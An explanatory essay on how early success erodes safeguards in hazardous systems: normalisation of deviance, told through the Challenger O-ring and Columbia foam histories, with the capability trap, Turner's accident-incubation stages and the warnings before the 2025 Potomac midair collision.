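# How early success erodes safeguards in engineered systems: normalisation of deviance and drift toward unchecked use

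## Safeguards, margins and why their benefit is hard to see

People who run hazardous or powerful systems protect them with inspections, alarms, written limits and second opinions. These protections often weaken after a long run without accidents. A crew shortens an inspection that has never found anything, or ignores an alarm that was false the last ten times. Sometimes this happens without anyone deciding to accept more danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named one form of this process the normalisation of deviance, after studying the decisions that led to the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. The same concern now applies to people who approve the actions of AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to do things such as run code or send messages.

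Driving without a seat belt shows the pattern on a small scale. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) calculated the odds of an accident from American data of the time. About one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury, so any single trip without a belt was almost certain to end well. A driver who leaves the belt off saves a little effort and almost always arrives safely, which encourages them to do it again, while a driver who wears it puts up with some discomfort and sees no benefit. Yet over fifty years of driving, or roughly 40,000 trips, the same odds add up to about a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal accident and a 1 in 3 chance of at least one disabling injury.

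### Safeguards, margins, near misses and production pressure

A safeguard is any device, rule, check or person meant to prevent a failure, as a brake inspection does, or to limit its harm, as a seat belt does. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of safeguards, which the psychologist James Reason compared to slices of Swiss cheese. As *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the image, every barrier has holes that open and close at random, and harm follows only when all the holes line up.

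The safety margin is the distance between how people are running a system and the point at which it fails. If a bridge would fail under 40 tonnes and the heaviest lorry on it weighs 25, the margin is 15 tonnes. Engineers often know the load far better than the failure point, so a margin can shrink without any instrument showing it. *Sociotechnical attributes of safe and unsafe work systems* places working systems along a continuum rather than sorting them into safe and unsafe. A system can move a long way along that continuum before anything breaks.

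A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a last safeguard. For example, a car might skid through a red light and stop a metre short of a bus. People can see this as a warning or as proof that the brakes work.

Production pressure is the push to meet schedules and budgets or match competitors, which makes safeguards look like delays. *Safer Systems* illustrates it with an invented conversation in which an industrialist asks an academic how to have fewer accidents. The academic replies that the staff should stop doing anything, but the industrialist also wants production to continue. Nearly every safeguard takes some time, money or attention from the work it protects, so someone has to keep justifying it.

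### Why people get little credit for prevention

A safeguard's cost appears every day on timesheets and invoices, but its benefit is hard to see because it consists of accidents that do not happen. In *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987), the organisational theorist Karl Weick called reliability a "dynamic non-event", which became the standard phrase for this difficulty. *HRO and RE* (Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019) explains that reliability is "dynamic" because people constantly make small adjustments to keep problems under control for the moment, and a "non-event" because the result is that nothing happens. An outsider who looks only at the result may conclude that the plant is naturally quiet.

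The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel objected that nobody can count non-events, or even notice them. He proposed redefining the event as an activity that goes well. Haavik and colleagues quote him as saying that even a failure rate as high as one in 10,000 leaves 9,999 successes to learn from. This helps if someone studies how the successes came about, as Hollnagel wants, but just counting them helps much less. Trips with and without a seat belt both count as successes, and the total is the same whether the margin is wide or nearly gone.

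The benefit of a safeguard is even harder to see when the hazard is rare. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which people managed an imaginary farm and chose whether to insure against five natural hazards. All five had the same expected loss (probability multiplied by size) and the same premium. When the hazard had a 1 in 4 chance of striking and would cost about $2,000, 73% of players insured. When it had a 1 in 500 chance and would cost them the farm, only 33% did. Economic theory of the time predicted the reverse, because people cannot absorb a ruinous loss themselves. Players seemed to treat insurance as an investment and bought the policies likely to pay out. A safeguard against a rare disaster is a poor investment in that sense, because most people who pay for it will never see a return.

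In the same study, the researchers tried to make the benefit easier to see. They gave one group of volunteers the odds for a single trip and another group the odds for 40,000 trips. Only 4 of the 41 people in the single-trip group (about 10%) thought the figures would change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of the other group expected to wear one more. The result is at best suggestive, because the volunteers were mostly students, they reported intentions rather than behaviour, and each set of odds came with a statement of what to conclude. The researchers doubted that the effect would survive further safe trips, and thought that compulsory belts or air bags might be the only way to protect most motorists.

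Something similar may happen with public money. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American disaster spending with election results and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. However, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which draws on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), legislators underestimate how much the public cares about preparation. Both findings can be true, because a voter may want flood defences and still be unable to tell, on election day, whose spending prevented a flood.

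### How cutting maintenance pays at first

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, the management researchers Nelson Repenning and John Sterman (2001) examined why firms so often abandon improvement methods that work. The title quotes an engineer at a car company, and the article draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as chemicals, oil, cars and semiconductors. Repenning and Sterman attribute the problem to a feedback loop, which also applies to many safeguards because so much of what protects a plant is maintenance, training and record-keeping.

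The loop starts with a gap between the output managers want and what they get. Managers can close it by making people work harder or by giving them time to improve the process. Overtime raises output at once, but only while it lasts. Improvement takes months in a simple process and can take years in a complicated one, but then it raises the output of every later hour. It does this by building up the capability of the process, which declines without continued upkeep because machines wear and procedures go out of date.

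When pressure rises, staff first give up breaks and evenings. Once they have no more hours to give, they take time from maintenance and training. Output then rises, because equipment does not deteriorate as soon as someone skips a service. Repenning and Sterman call this delay a "grace period". A supervisor who postpones maintenance avoids downtime and saves money at first, but faces lower yields and more breakdowns later. Output then falls short again, managers push harder, and staff skip more maintenance. This cycle, known as the capability trap, repeats from a lower level of capability each time.

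Managers often learn the wrong lesson from this, as a worked example in the article shows. Suppose a manager puts pressure on workers and gets the equivalent of six more productive hours from each of them per week. Two of those hours came from shorter breaks and less web-surfing, and the other four from training and improvement work that staff quietly dropped. The manager credits all six to greater effort, and so overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. When output falls months later, the manager concludes that people are slacking again. Firms strengthen this habit because they tend to promote people who rescue failing projects over those who keep projects from failing.

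The evidence that firms can run the loop in the other direction comes mainly from two companies:

- **Du Pont.** The chemicals firm found in 1991 that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, per dollar of plant value, than the industry's leaders, and that its plants ran for 10–15% less of the time. At plants that adopted a programme of planned maintenance, direct maintenance costs fell by 20% on average. At 23 comparable plants that did not, costs rose by 7%.
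- **BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio.** Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of a similar programme. The average time between pump failures eventually went from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents and lost hours fell by a factor of four.

Neither case is a controlled trial. Repenning and Sterman do not say that the Du Pont plants were chosen at random, and the Lima staff were working under a threat of closure, which may explain some of their effort. Still, the early rise in costs at Lima is what the model predicts, and it shows why a manager judged on this quarter's figures would hesitate to start.

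The benefit of maintenance is harder to see when it protects against rare disasters than when it keeps pumps running. Neglected pumps break down within months or years, and often enough for the plant to count the failures. But a plant that neglects its defence against a rare explosion may get no sign of the problem until the explosion happens, which could be after everyone who made the cut has retired.

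### The argument in five premises

These observations fit together into an argument that applies to any system with safeguards:

1. A system with a weakened safeguard usually still works.
2. The people running it take the good outcomes as evidence that the safeguard mattered less than they had thought.
3. Relaxing the safeguard saves time or money at once.
4. The relaxed practice becomes the baseline from which they judge the next step.
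5. The hazard has not shrunk to match.

The conclusion is that risk rises without anyone deciding that it should.

A system can keep working with a safeguard missing (premise 1), as some invented figures show. Suppose a plant has three independent barriers, each of which fails on one demand in a hundred. All three fail together once in a million demands. If the staff neglect one barrier until it is useless, this rises to once in 10,000, a hundredfold increase in risk. With 1,000 demands a year, the plant will still get through about nine years in ten without an accident. Real barriers are rarely independent, so real figures would be worse, but the staff would find any change just as hard to see.

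Premise 2 is a psychological claim that people often assert without much proof. The University of Michigan's *Managing the Unexpected*, for example, warns that success "breeds overconfidence in current practices". The claim needs testing against experiments and cases, partly because learning from good outcomes is not foolish in itself. A team does learn something from a hundred safe runs, though people dispute how much.

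The immediate saving (premise 3) is the least controversial part, and the grace period describes it well. The shifting baseline (premise 4) matters because it turns one relaxation into a series. Each new shortcut looks small when a team compares it with last month's practice, even if the total departure from the original standard would soon look alarming. Repenning and Sterman saw something similar in firms where working harder began as an emergency response and became the normal way to hit targets, though they tracked workloads, not judgements of risk.

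The conclusion depends on premise 5, because sometimes the hazard really has shrunk. Engineers who fit a more durable pump seal, for example, can justifiably lengthen the interval between services. An outsider could mistake this for neglect, since in both cases the crew services the pump less often and nothing goes wrong. But these engineers can name what changed in the equipment, while a team that can cite only its clean record has not shown that the hazard is any smaller.

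### Open decisions and knowing violations

An open decision to remove a safeguard can look like drift from outside. A company may drop a second inspection after weighing its cost against the risk, and record who approved the change and why. The decision may be bad, but other people can find it, argue with it and reverse it. Budget cuts are a mixed case. When chemical firms cut costs after the oil crisis of 1973, managers openly chose to spend less. Breakdowns had to be repaired whatever the budget, so the firms cut preventive maintenance, and more breakdowns followed. It is much less clear that anyone had decided to accept those extra breakdowns.

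The other case is knowingly breaking a rule for gain. Engineers at one firm that Repenning and Sterman studied called their weekly progress review the "liars club". Each overstated progress and hid known defects, hoping that a colleague's problem would come to light first and give everyone more time. Concealment helps distinguish this from a gradual slip in standards, because people whose standards have slipped gradually usually describe their practice openly, thinking it acceptable.

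The categories can overlap within one organisation. Workers who knowingly skip a check to meet a target have good reason to hide it. The better they hide it, the more their managers sincerely believe that the good results prove the plant can run at the new pace without any loss of safety.

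## Normalisation of deviance: the Space Shuttle's O-rings and foam

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission reported that NASA managers were under heavy pressure to launch on time and went ahead against the advice of engineers. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she was collecting examples of misconduct by organisations and wanted one that did not involve a profit-seeking company. She chose Challenger because she thought people had knowingly broken rules to meet a target. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined the three most disputed rule violations in the commission's report and concluded that officials had followed NASA's rules each time, so she abandoned her hypothesis and started again.

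Vaughan published a different explanation in 1996 in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, reissued with a new preface in 2015. She called it normalisation of deviance, the process by which the people responsible for a safety standard come to judge a departure from it acceptable because nothing bad followed. The word "deviance" describes how the conduct looks to outsiders. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that the same conduct can come to seem ordinary to insiders.

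In NASA's decisions about the Shuttle's booster rockets, Vaughan found the same sequence launch after launch:

1. Engineers inspect the hardware after a flight and find damage that the design did not allow for.
2. They officially acknowledge it as a possible danger.
3. They analyse it.
4. Engineers and managers officially accept the risk.
5. The Shuttle flies again and returns safely.

When new damage appeared, engineers compared it with what they had accepted last time rather than with the original standard. If it was slightly worse but the analysis still looked reassuring, the limit on acceptable damage was raised.

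### How the booster joint worked

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the history of the failed part in *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of its 1986 report. Each Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters made by the contractor Morton Thiokol. Each booster was a stack of four steel cases. At each joint, a tongue around the rim of one case fitted into a groove around the rim of the next. Two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap, and a layer of putty separated them from the burning fuel.

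At ignition, gas pressure drove the putty towards the rings. The putty compressed the air in front of it, and the air pushed the primary ring into the gap, sealing it. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring was supposed to seal the gap instead. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original standard allowed no damage.

In 1977, four years before the first flight, engineers tested a case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. They expected the two sides of the joint to press together, but the sides bent apart by as much as 0.052 inch (1.3 mm). If this happened in flight, the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, thought it would, and wrote that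 making no change to the design was "unacceptable". He also took the data to two O-ring manufacturers, and staff at one suggested a different type of seal. NASA and Thiokol fitted larger rings and thicker metal shims to tighten the joint, but kept the basic design.

In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the motor passed 40% of its maximum pressure. They reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", which meant that a single failure could destroy the Shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, but officials waived the requirement in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Many of those involved still believed that the secondary ring would usually work. Glynn Lunney, who then ran the Shuttle programme, told the Commission that he had expected two working seals unless the parts happened to fit together badly.

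### From the first erosion to the last flight

These flights did the most to change or test what NASA and Thiokol would accept. Field joints connect the cases to each other, and the nozzle joint connects the lowest case to the nozzle.

| Flight | Joint temperature | Damage | What officials did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F (21°C) | Erosion of 0.053 inch on a primary ring in a field joint | Left it out of the next flight's readiness review |
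| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F (14°C) | Erosion of up to 0.050 inch in a field joint; erosion in a nozzle joint | Calculated a maximum depth and approved the next flight |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F (12°C) | Hot gas past the primary ring in two field joints; first sign of heat on a secondary ring | Accepted the risk |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F (24°C) | Primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inch and never sealed; secondary ring lost 0.032 inch | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every flight |
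| 61-A, October 1985 | 75°F (24°C) | Hot gas past the primary ring in two field joints | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| 61-C, January 1986 | 58°F (14°C) | Erosion in a field joint | Launched Challenger 16 days later |

The erosion in 1981 was the deepest ever found in a field joint on a recovered booster. No field joint showed damage again for more than two years, so at first nobody saw a trend.

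The standard changed in writing after the 41-B flight in 1984. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could erode at most 0.090 inch of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inch missing had still sealed, which left a margin of about 5%. Marshall therefore recorded that the erosion was no reason to stop launches, and the top-level review approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". At the same time, NASA headquarters asked for a formal review of the seals, but the final answer did not arrive until August 1985.

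One of the safeguards, the leak test, made the damage more frequent. After stacking the cases, crews blew air between the two rings. At low pressure the putty could hold the air back and hide a faulty ring, so NASA and Thiokol raised the pressure in steps, from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and at ignition hot gas shot through them onto the rings. Field joints had only one case of damage in the first nine flights, but after the change to 200 pounds, more than half of all flights had field joint damage. The share of flights with nozzle joint damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Witnesses from Thiokol and NASA told the Commission that they had known about the connection between the pressure and the damage. They kept the higher pressure to be sure that each joint passed its test.

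The January 1985 flight was the coldest up to then. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the boosters afterwards, found the grease between the rings as black as coal, which meant hot gas had got past the primary ring. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely, but judged the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable". Its 18-page analysis reached NASA headquarters as a single page that did not mention temperature. Thiokol then tested how well a squeezed ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In a real joint, the secondary ring had a good chance of sealing only in the first 0.17 seconds.

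The damage on 51-B that April was almost twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which formally marked the problem as one to address before every flight, but he waived it six times before Challenger. He reasoned that the primary ring had been faulty from the start, and that the stronger leak check would now catch such a ring before launch. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had been wrong about the nozzle joint, it was at least suspect for the field joints.

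In July 1985, Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering that the company could lose a flight. In October, a report by his colleague Robert Ebeling on the team trying to fix the seals began with the word "HELP!". Yet in December, with no fix ready, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system. When the Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, the system showed the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry a mistake and said it was why the constraint had not come up in Challenger's readiness reviews.

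### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The forecast for the morning of Challenger's launch was 26°F (−3°C). *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, another chapter of the Presidential Commission's report, describes how Thiokol's engineers tried to stop the launch. On a call with NASA the evening before, they recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature flown so far. Boisjoly feared that a cold ring would seal too slowly, and he later compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. He could not quantify the risk when asked.

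Someone else on the call pointed out that hot gas had also passed a ring in October at 75°F, so cold could not be the only cause. The managers had compared only the flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included, a comparison neither NASA nor Thiokol had made. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the field joints, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. One of those twenty could not be checked because its boosters sank.

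Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again. Then Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol rejoined the call to recommend launching.

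Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that a booster was ready to fly. That night its staff were trying to prove that the joint would fail, and they could not. He said he did not notice the reversal until days later. Marshall's managers did not tell the two officials above them in the launch chain about the dispute. When Challenger lifted off, its joints were at 31°F (−1°C), 22°F colder than on any earlier flight.

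### What nobody decided

Standards slipped without a decision to lower them, even though NASA documented its decisions extensively. Every flight went through four levels of formal review, and at each level named people certified that the Shuttle was ready.

However, each time, reviewers checked only whether the latest damage fell within past experience. Once a flight had returned safely, any damage it had suffered became part of that experience. Reviewers did not compare the practice of 1985 with the original expectation that hot gas would never reach the rings. A commissioner suggested to Mulloy that the criteria for flying had expanded as the damage grew, and Mulloy agreed. The Commission also criticised tracking only problems that fell outside earlier experience, because this allowed serious ones to disappear from the system.

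So people decided on each step separately but never considered whether to accept all the steps together. Some might have refused if anyone had asked. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, said that if he had known in 1982 that the joint lacked a dependable backup, he would have insisted on starting a redesign at once.

The 1983 waiver is a partial exception, because an official at headquarters explicitly approved flying without a guaranteed backup. But the waiver permitted a weakness in the design without setting a limit on damage to the rings. NASA later changed how much damage it would tolerate, one flight at a time.

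### Why the limit kept moving

Vaughan worked from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of interview transcripts. She concluded that three causes had acted together and that none would have been enough alone.

The culture of the work group explains how the people closest to the joint came to trust it. They saw the damage one incident at a time, and each incident was easy to explain. Sometimes a fix seemed to work because several clean flights followed. At other times the damage had an unusual cause that seemed unlikely to recur, such as the record cold snap before the January 1985 launch. Once the damage became common, it began to look normal for the joint. Engineers and managers worked out the explanations together, and the first limit they agreed on became the precedent for the next.

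Production pressure explains why nobody stopped to question the belief. Congress and the White House had cut the Shuttle's budget, and NASA had to fly often to justify its remaining funding. A booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea, whereas O-ring erosion had no serious economic cost. NASA still halted flights to repair a cracked fuel duct and often delayed launches, so the pressure did not override every safety concern. It had the most influence on ambiguous problems, which the Shuttle seemed to tolerate and which would have taken a long delay to investigate thoroughly.

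The third cause is what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which division of labour and hierarchy keep safety information from those who decide, without anyone hiding it. Many people at NASA knew that the O-rings were eroding, but those at the top did not know how serious the damage was. At the lowest level of review, engineers could argue for a day over thick packs of charts. By the top level, the same material had been cut to two pages and ten minutes, and it no longer included the engineers' doubts. NASA's safety staff could not make up for this, because they depended on the project's engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

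### Feynman on safety factors and Russian roulette

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, wrote a separate appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. In it, he attacked the idea that survivable damage was reassuring. Officials had noted that the erosion on the January 1985 flight went only a third of the way to the centre of the ring, whereas a ring cut in an experiment had failed only when the cut reached the centre. They concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

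Feynman answered with the example of a bridge. Engineers may build a bridge to stand three times its expected load, to allow for weak materials or unexpectedly heavy traffic. If the expected load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed and there is no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing. Nobody had designed the O-rings to erode, so the erosion showed that engineers did not understand the joint. They therefore could not rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

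Feynman compared continued flying to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan disagreed, arguing that NASA's engineers had not simply trusted to luck, because they had calculations and tests to support every flight. She is right about what they did, but Feynman had examined those calculations too. The erosion model was a curve fitted to scattered data, and some of the points were twice or half the value it predicted, so a 5% margin meant very little.

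Feynman found a similar loosening of standards in the main engines. Under the original rule, NASA would approve an engine for a given running time only if two test engines had run for twice as long without failing. Cracks then appeared in turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and officials made that time the new limit. They also stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only complete breaks, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. This is useful evidence for the general pattern because it comes from a different machine than the O-ring case, and Feynman described it ten years before Vaughan's book.

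He also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure meant that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

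This gap between managers' and engineers' estimates is some evidence against Vaughan's claim that the two groups shared one view of the risk. But the estimates covered the loss of a Shuttle from any cause, and engineers could have thought the whole vehicle risky and still accepted this joint. It is also unclear how far managers believed their own figure, and Feynman wondered whether they meant it for outside audiences.

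### Did culture or power cause the launch?

The Commission largely blamed managers. Vaughan replied that its members had misread NASA. They were shocked to find "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but they hadn't looked at the charts for other parts of the Shuttle, which used the same words. They took "waiving" a constraint to mean ignoring it, when a waiver was a signed document that followed an extra review. They had only a few months to work, and they called only seven of the fifteen working engineers who had taken part in the teleconference, the seven who opposed the launch.

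Much of Vaughan's account is persuasive, but she seems to go too far in saying that officials kept to the rules. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the programme office above them, and the Commission found that nobody had reported this one. Vaughan also points out that Ray objected only to leaving the joint unchanged, and later helped to improve it. That is true of his 1977 report, but in 1979 he drafted a memo, which his branch chief signed, calling Thiokol's view that the design was adequate "completely unacceptable".

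Some of the engineers involved attributed the launch to pressure from above. Boisjoly testified that the managers were under a lot of pressure to launch, and that nobody asked him to contribute to the final decision. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told NASA's managers that he would not want to be the one explaining the launch to a board of inquiry. When Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, Boisjoly told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He was the only one who objected to her interpretation.

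Charles Perrow, a sociologist known for arguing that accidents are inevitable in some complex systems, took a similar view. He thought Vaughan had used culture to explain a decision that was better explained by power. He saw the launch as an ordinary case of managers overruling engineers who knew better.

Vaughan's best reply is that, in the years before the teleconference, the engineers who opposed the launch had themselves written the analyses judging the erosion acceptable, flight after flight. They were not afraid to stop a launch either, since they had earlier brought about a two-month delay. Power does not easily explain why they kept approving a damaged joint.

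Power explains more about the final night. NASA, the customer, was openly displeased, and the contractor's managers overruled their own engineers after a private discussion. Mason claimed that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, but he had a strong motive to say so. Culture also contributed. Boisjoly told the Commission that managers had a right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide, so he saw no point in protesting further. Years later, in *System Effects*, Vaughan moved closer to Perrow's view when she criticised the Commission for leaving out managers' power over engineers, which had stifled engineers' input in crucial decisions.

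The two explanations are compatible if they apply to different stages. Normalisation of deviance explains well how NASA came to fly with a joint that eroded regularly, but it explains less well why NASA went ahead with a launch that the engineers who knew the joint best were openly trying to stop.

### Columbia and the foam

On 1 February 2003 the Shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing, and the damage let hot gas into the wing. At a press conference a few days later, the Shuttle programme manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam and said "We were comfortable with it", doubting that it could have been the cause.

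The Shuttle's original requirements allowed no debris from the tank to strike the vehicle, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights with usable photographs. Crews repaired the dents after each landing, and NASA gradually came to treat the strikes as a maintenance matter. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, foam from the same area of the tank hit one of the boosters. NASA had classed the earlier losses it noticed from that area as in-flight anomalies, which had to be resolved before the next launch. This time managers only assigned the tank's engineers to find the cause, and then moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight.

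Vaughan concluded that the same three causes were at work. Columbia is not an independent test of her theory, because she worked on the Board's staff and the Board used her research on Challenger for comparison. But the counts of foam loss and the change of category do not depend on her theory and fit the sequence well.

Columbia is also evidence against the idea that a few bad managers caused the Challenger accident. After 1986, NASA transferred some of the managers responsible and others retired early, yet the same pattern returned with different people. Columbia does much less to settle the argument with Perrow, because the imbalance of power also persisted. The Rogers Commission had asked for an independent safety office with direct authority over safety staff across the agency. NASA set up the office without that authority, and local safety teams still got their funding from the projects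 they were meant to check.

### When the term applies

People now use "normalisation of deviance" for almost any lapse in standards, which makes it less useful. Vaughan's two cases suggest five conditions:

1. A standard existed before the departures began. For the O-rings it was no damage, and for the foam no debris.
2. The people responsible knew about the departures. A crack that nobody has noticed is a different problem.
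3. They sincerely judged the departures acceptable, and would have defended them openly to a colleague or an inspector.
4. They did so partly because earlier departures had ended well, and not because the hazard itself had shrunk.
5. Each departure they accepted became the starting point for judging the next, so a single open decision to lower a standard does not qualify.

The third condition is usually the hardest to check, because after an accident everyone has a reason to claim good faith. Documents from before the accident are better evidence, particularly if they show that people recorded the departure and explained why they accepted it. NASA and Thiokol, for example, had recorded erosion depths throughout their charts before the accident.

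The airbag maker Takata does not meet this condition. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to fraud in an American court, admitting that for about fifteen years it had given carmakers false test reports on its inflators, the devices that fill an airbag in a crash. Its executives kept withholding accurate results even after inflators had burst and killed people. The false reports show that this was not drift, though it could look like drift from outside because the dangerous part stayed in use for years while most cars that carried it came to no harm.

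## Accident incubation and practical drift

NASA's engineers knew that the O-rings were eroding and came to accept it. In many other accidents, nobody saw the whole danger beforehand. One office held part of the evidence and another held the rest, or two teams each changed how they worked without telling the other. Eighteen years before Vaughan's book, the British sociologist Barry Turner explained how warnings go unheeded in this way, and she drew on his work. Later researchers tried to explain why ordinary work moves towards an accident.

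### Turner's six stages of a disaster

Turner set out his theory in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He had read 84 official reports on British accidents, covering eleven years, and studied three accidents most closely. In 1966, a heap of colliery waste slid onto a village school at Aberfan in Wales. In 1968, an express train hit a lorry carrying a 120-ton transformer over a level crossing at Hixon in Staffordshire. In 1973, about fifty people died in a fire at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man.

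For Turner, a disaster is mainly a collapse of beliefs. People think they understand a hazard and have it under control, and then discover that they do not. He divided the process into six stages:

1. **Starting point.** People share beliefs about a hazard, and their laws, codes and customs fit those beliefs.
2. **Incubation.** Events that contradict the beliefs build up, but people miss them, misread them or never put them together.
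3. **Precipitating event.** Something happens that nobody can ignore, and it exposes the beliefs as wrong.
4. **Onset.** The harm begins.
5. **Rescue and salvage.** People make quick changes to save lives and property.
6. **Readjustment.** An inquiry works out what happened, and people revise their beliefs and precautions to match.

Accident incubation can last for years, and Turner found several reasons why people miss warnings during it. One is that an organisation's shared beliefs about what is dangerous affect what its staff look for. The National Coal Board, which ran Britain's mines, worried about dangers underground and paid little attention to waste heaps, despite earlier slides. According to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2016), the Aberfan inquiry's report has almost 100 pages on these slides, including a large one in 1939 about five miles from Aberfan.

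Organisations also discount what outsiders tell them. Three years before the Aberfan slide, a local council engineer wrote to the Coal Board about the danger from slurry above the school. After the slide, which killed 144 people, the Board's chairman blamed an unknown spring under the heap. The British Academy's *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath* recounts that villagers replied they had known about the spring all their lives.

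At Hixon, the danger from overhead electric cables distracted the lorry's crew and their police escort as the lorry crept over the automatic crossing at about two miles an hour. The train arrived 24 seconds after the warning lights began to flash. Turner called this kind of distraction a decoy, because people who have dealt with one danger can feel that they have dealt with all of them. British Rail had expected drivers of slow loads to telephone the signalman before crossing, but nobody in the convoy did. Turner noticed that accidents often involve strangers like these, whom an organisation cannot easily train.

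Other warnings get lost because no single person has all the information, or because staff are too busy to sort through it. Some rules look so outdated that people stop obeying them. Even people who notice a growing danger tend to underestimate it or put off raising the alarm.

Turner read only about accidents, and investigators look for warnings once they know what went wrong. He therefore could not tell how many other waste heaps and level crossings had produced similar warnings without an accident.

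### The warnings before the 2025 Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) noted in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), has enough detail to trace the accident through Turner's stages.

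The starting point was a chart of helicopter routes that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first published in 1986. The FAA both regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control. Route 4 followed the bank of the Potomac opposite the airport, and by 2025 its maximum height was 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on a normal descent to runway 33, one of the airport's shorter runways. The gap shrank if the helicopter flew further out over the river, and the chart set no limit on how far out it could go.

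The FAA relied on crews and controllers, rather than the route's design, to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart. But most of the Army pilots whom the NTSB interviewed believed that staying at or below the route's maximum height would keep them clear of airliners.

Evidence against this belief built up for years. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and commercial aeroplanes near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those encounters, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. Radar data from 2018 onwards contained 348 encounters at 500 feet or less involving helicopters on Route 4 or the adjoining Route 1.

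A close pass could be legal if the pilot had the other aircraft in sight, which radar does not show. Many of the 15,214 encounters were probably of this kind. Still, 85 very close passes in just over three years should have prompted someone to ask how much the arrangement depended on luck.

### Who held the data, and why nobody acted

The FAA had most of the evidence but had not combined it. Its staff did not routinely count the radar encounters and produced the main totals only after the crash. One automated tool flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, not how close the aircraft had come to colliding. FAA officials later admitted that they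 had missed the signs.

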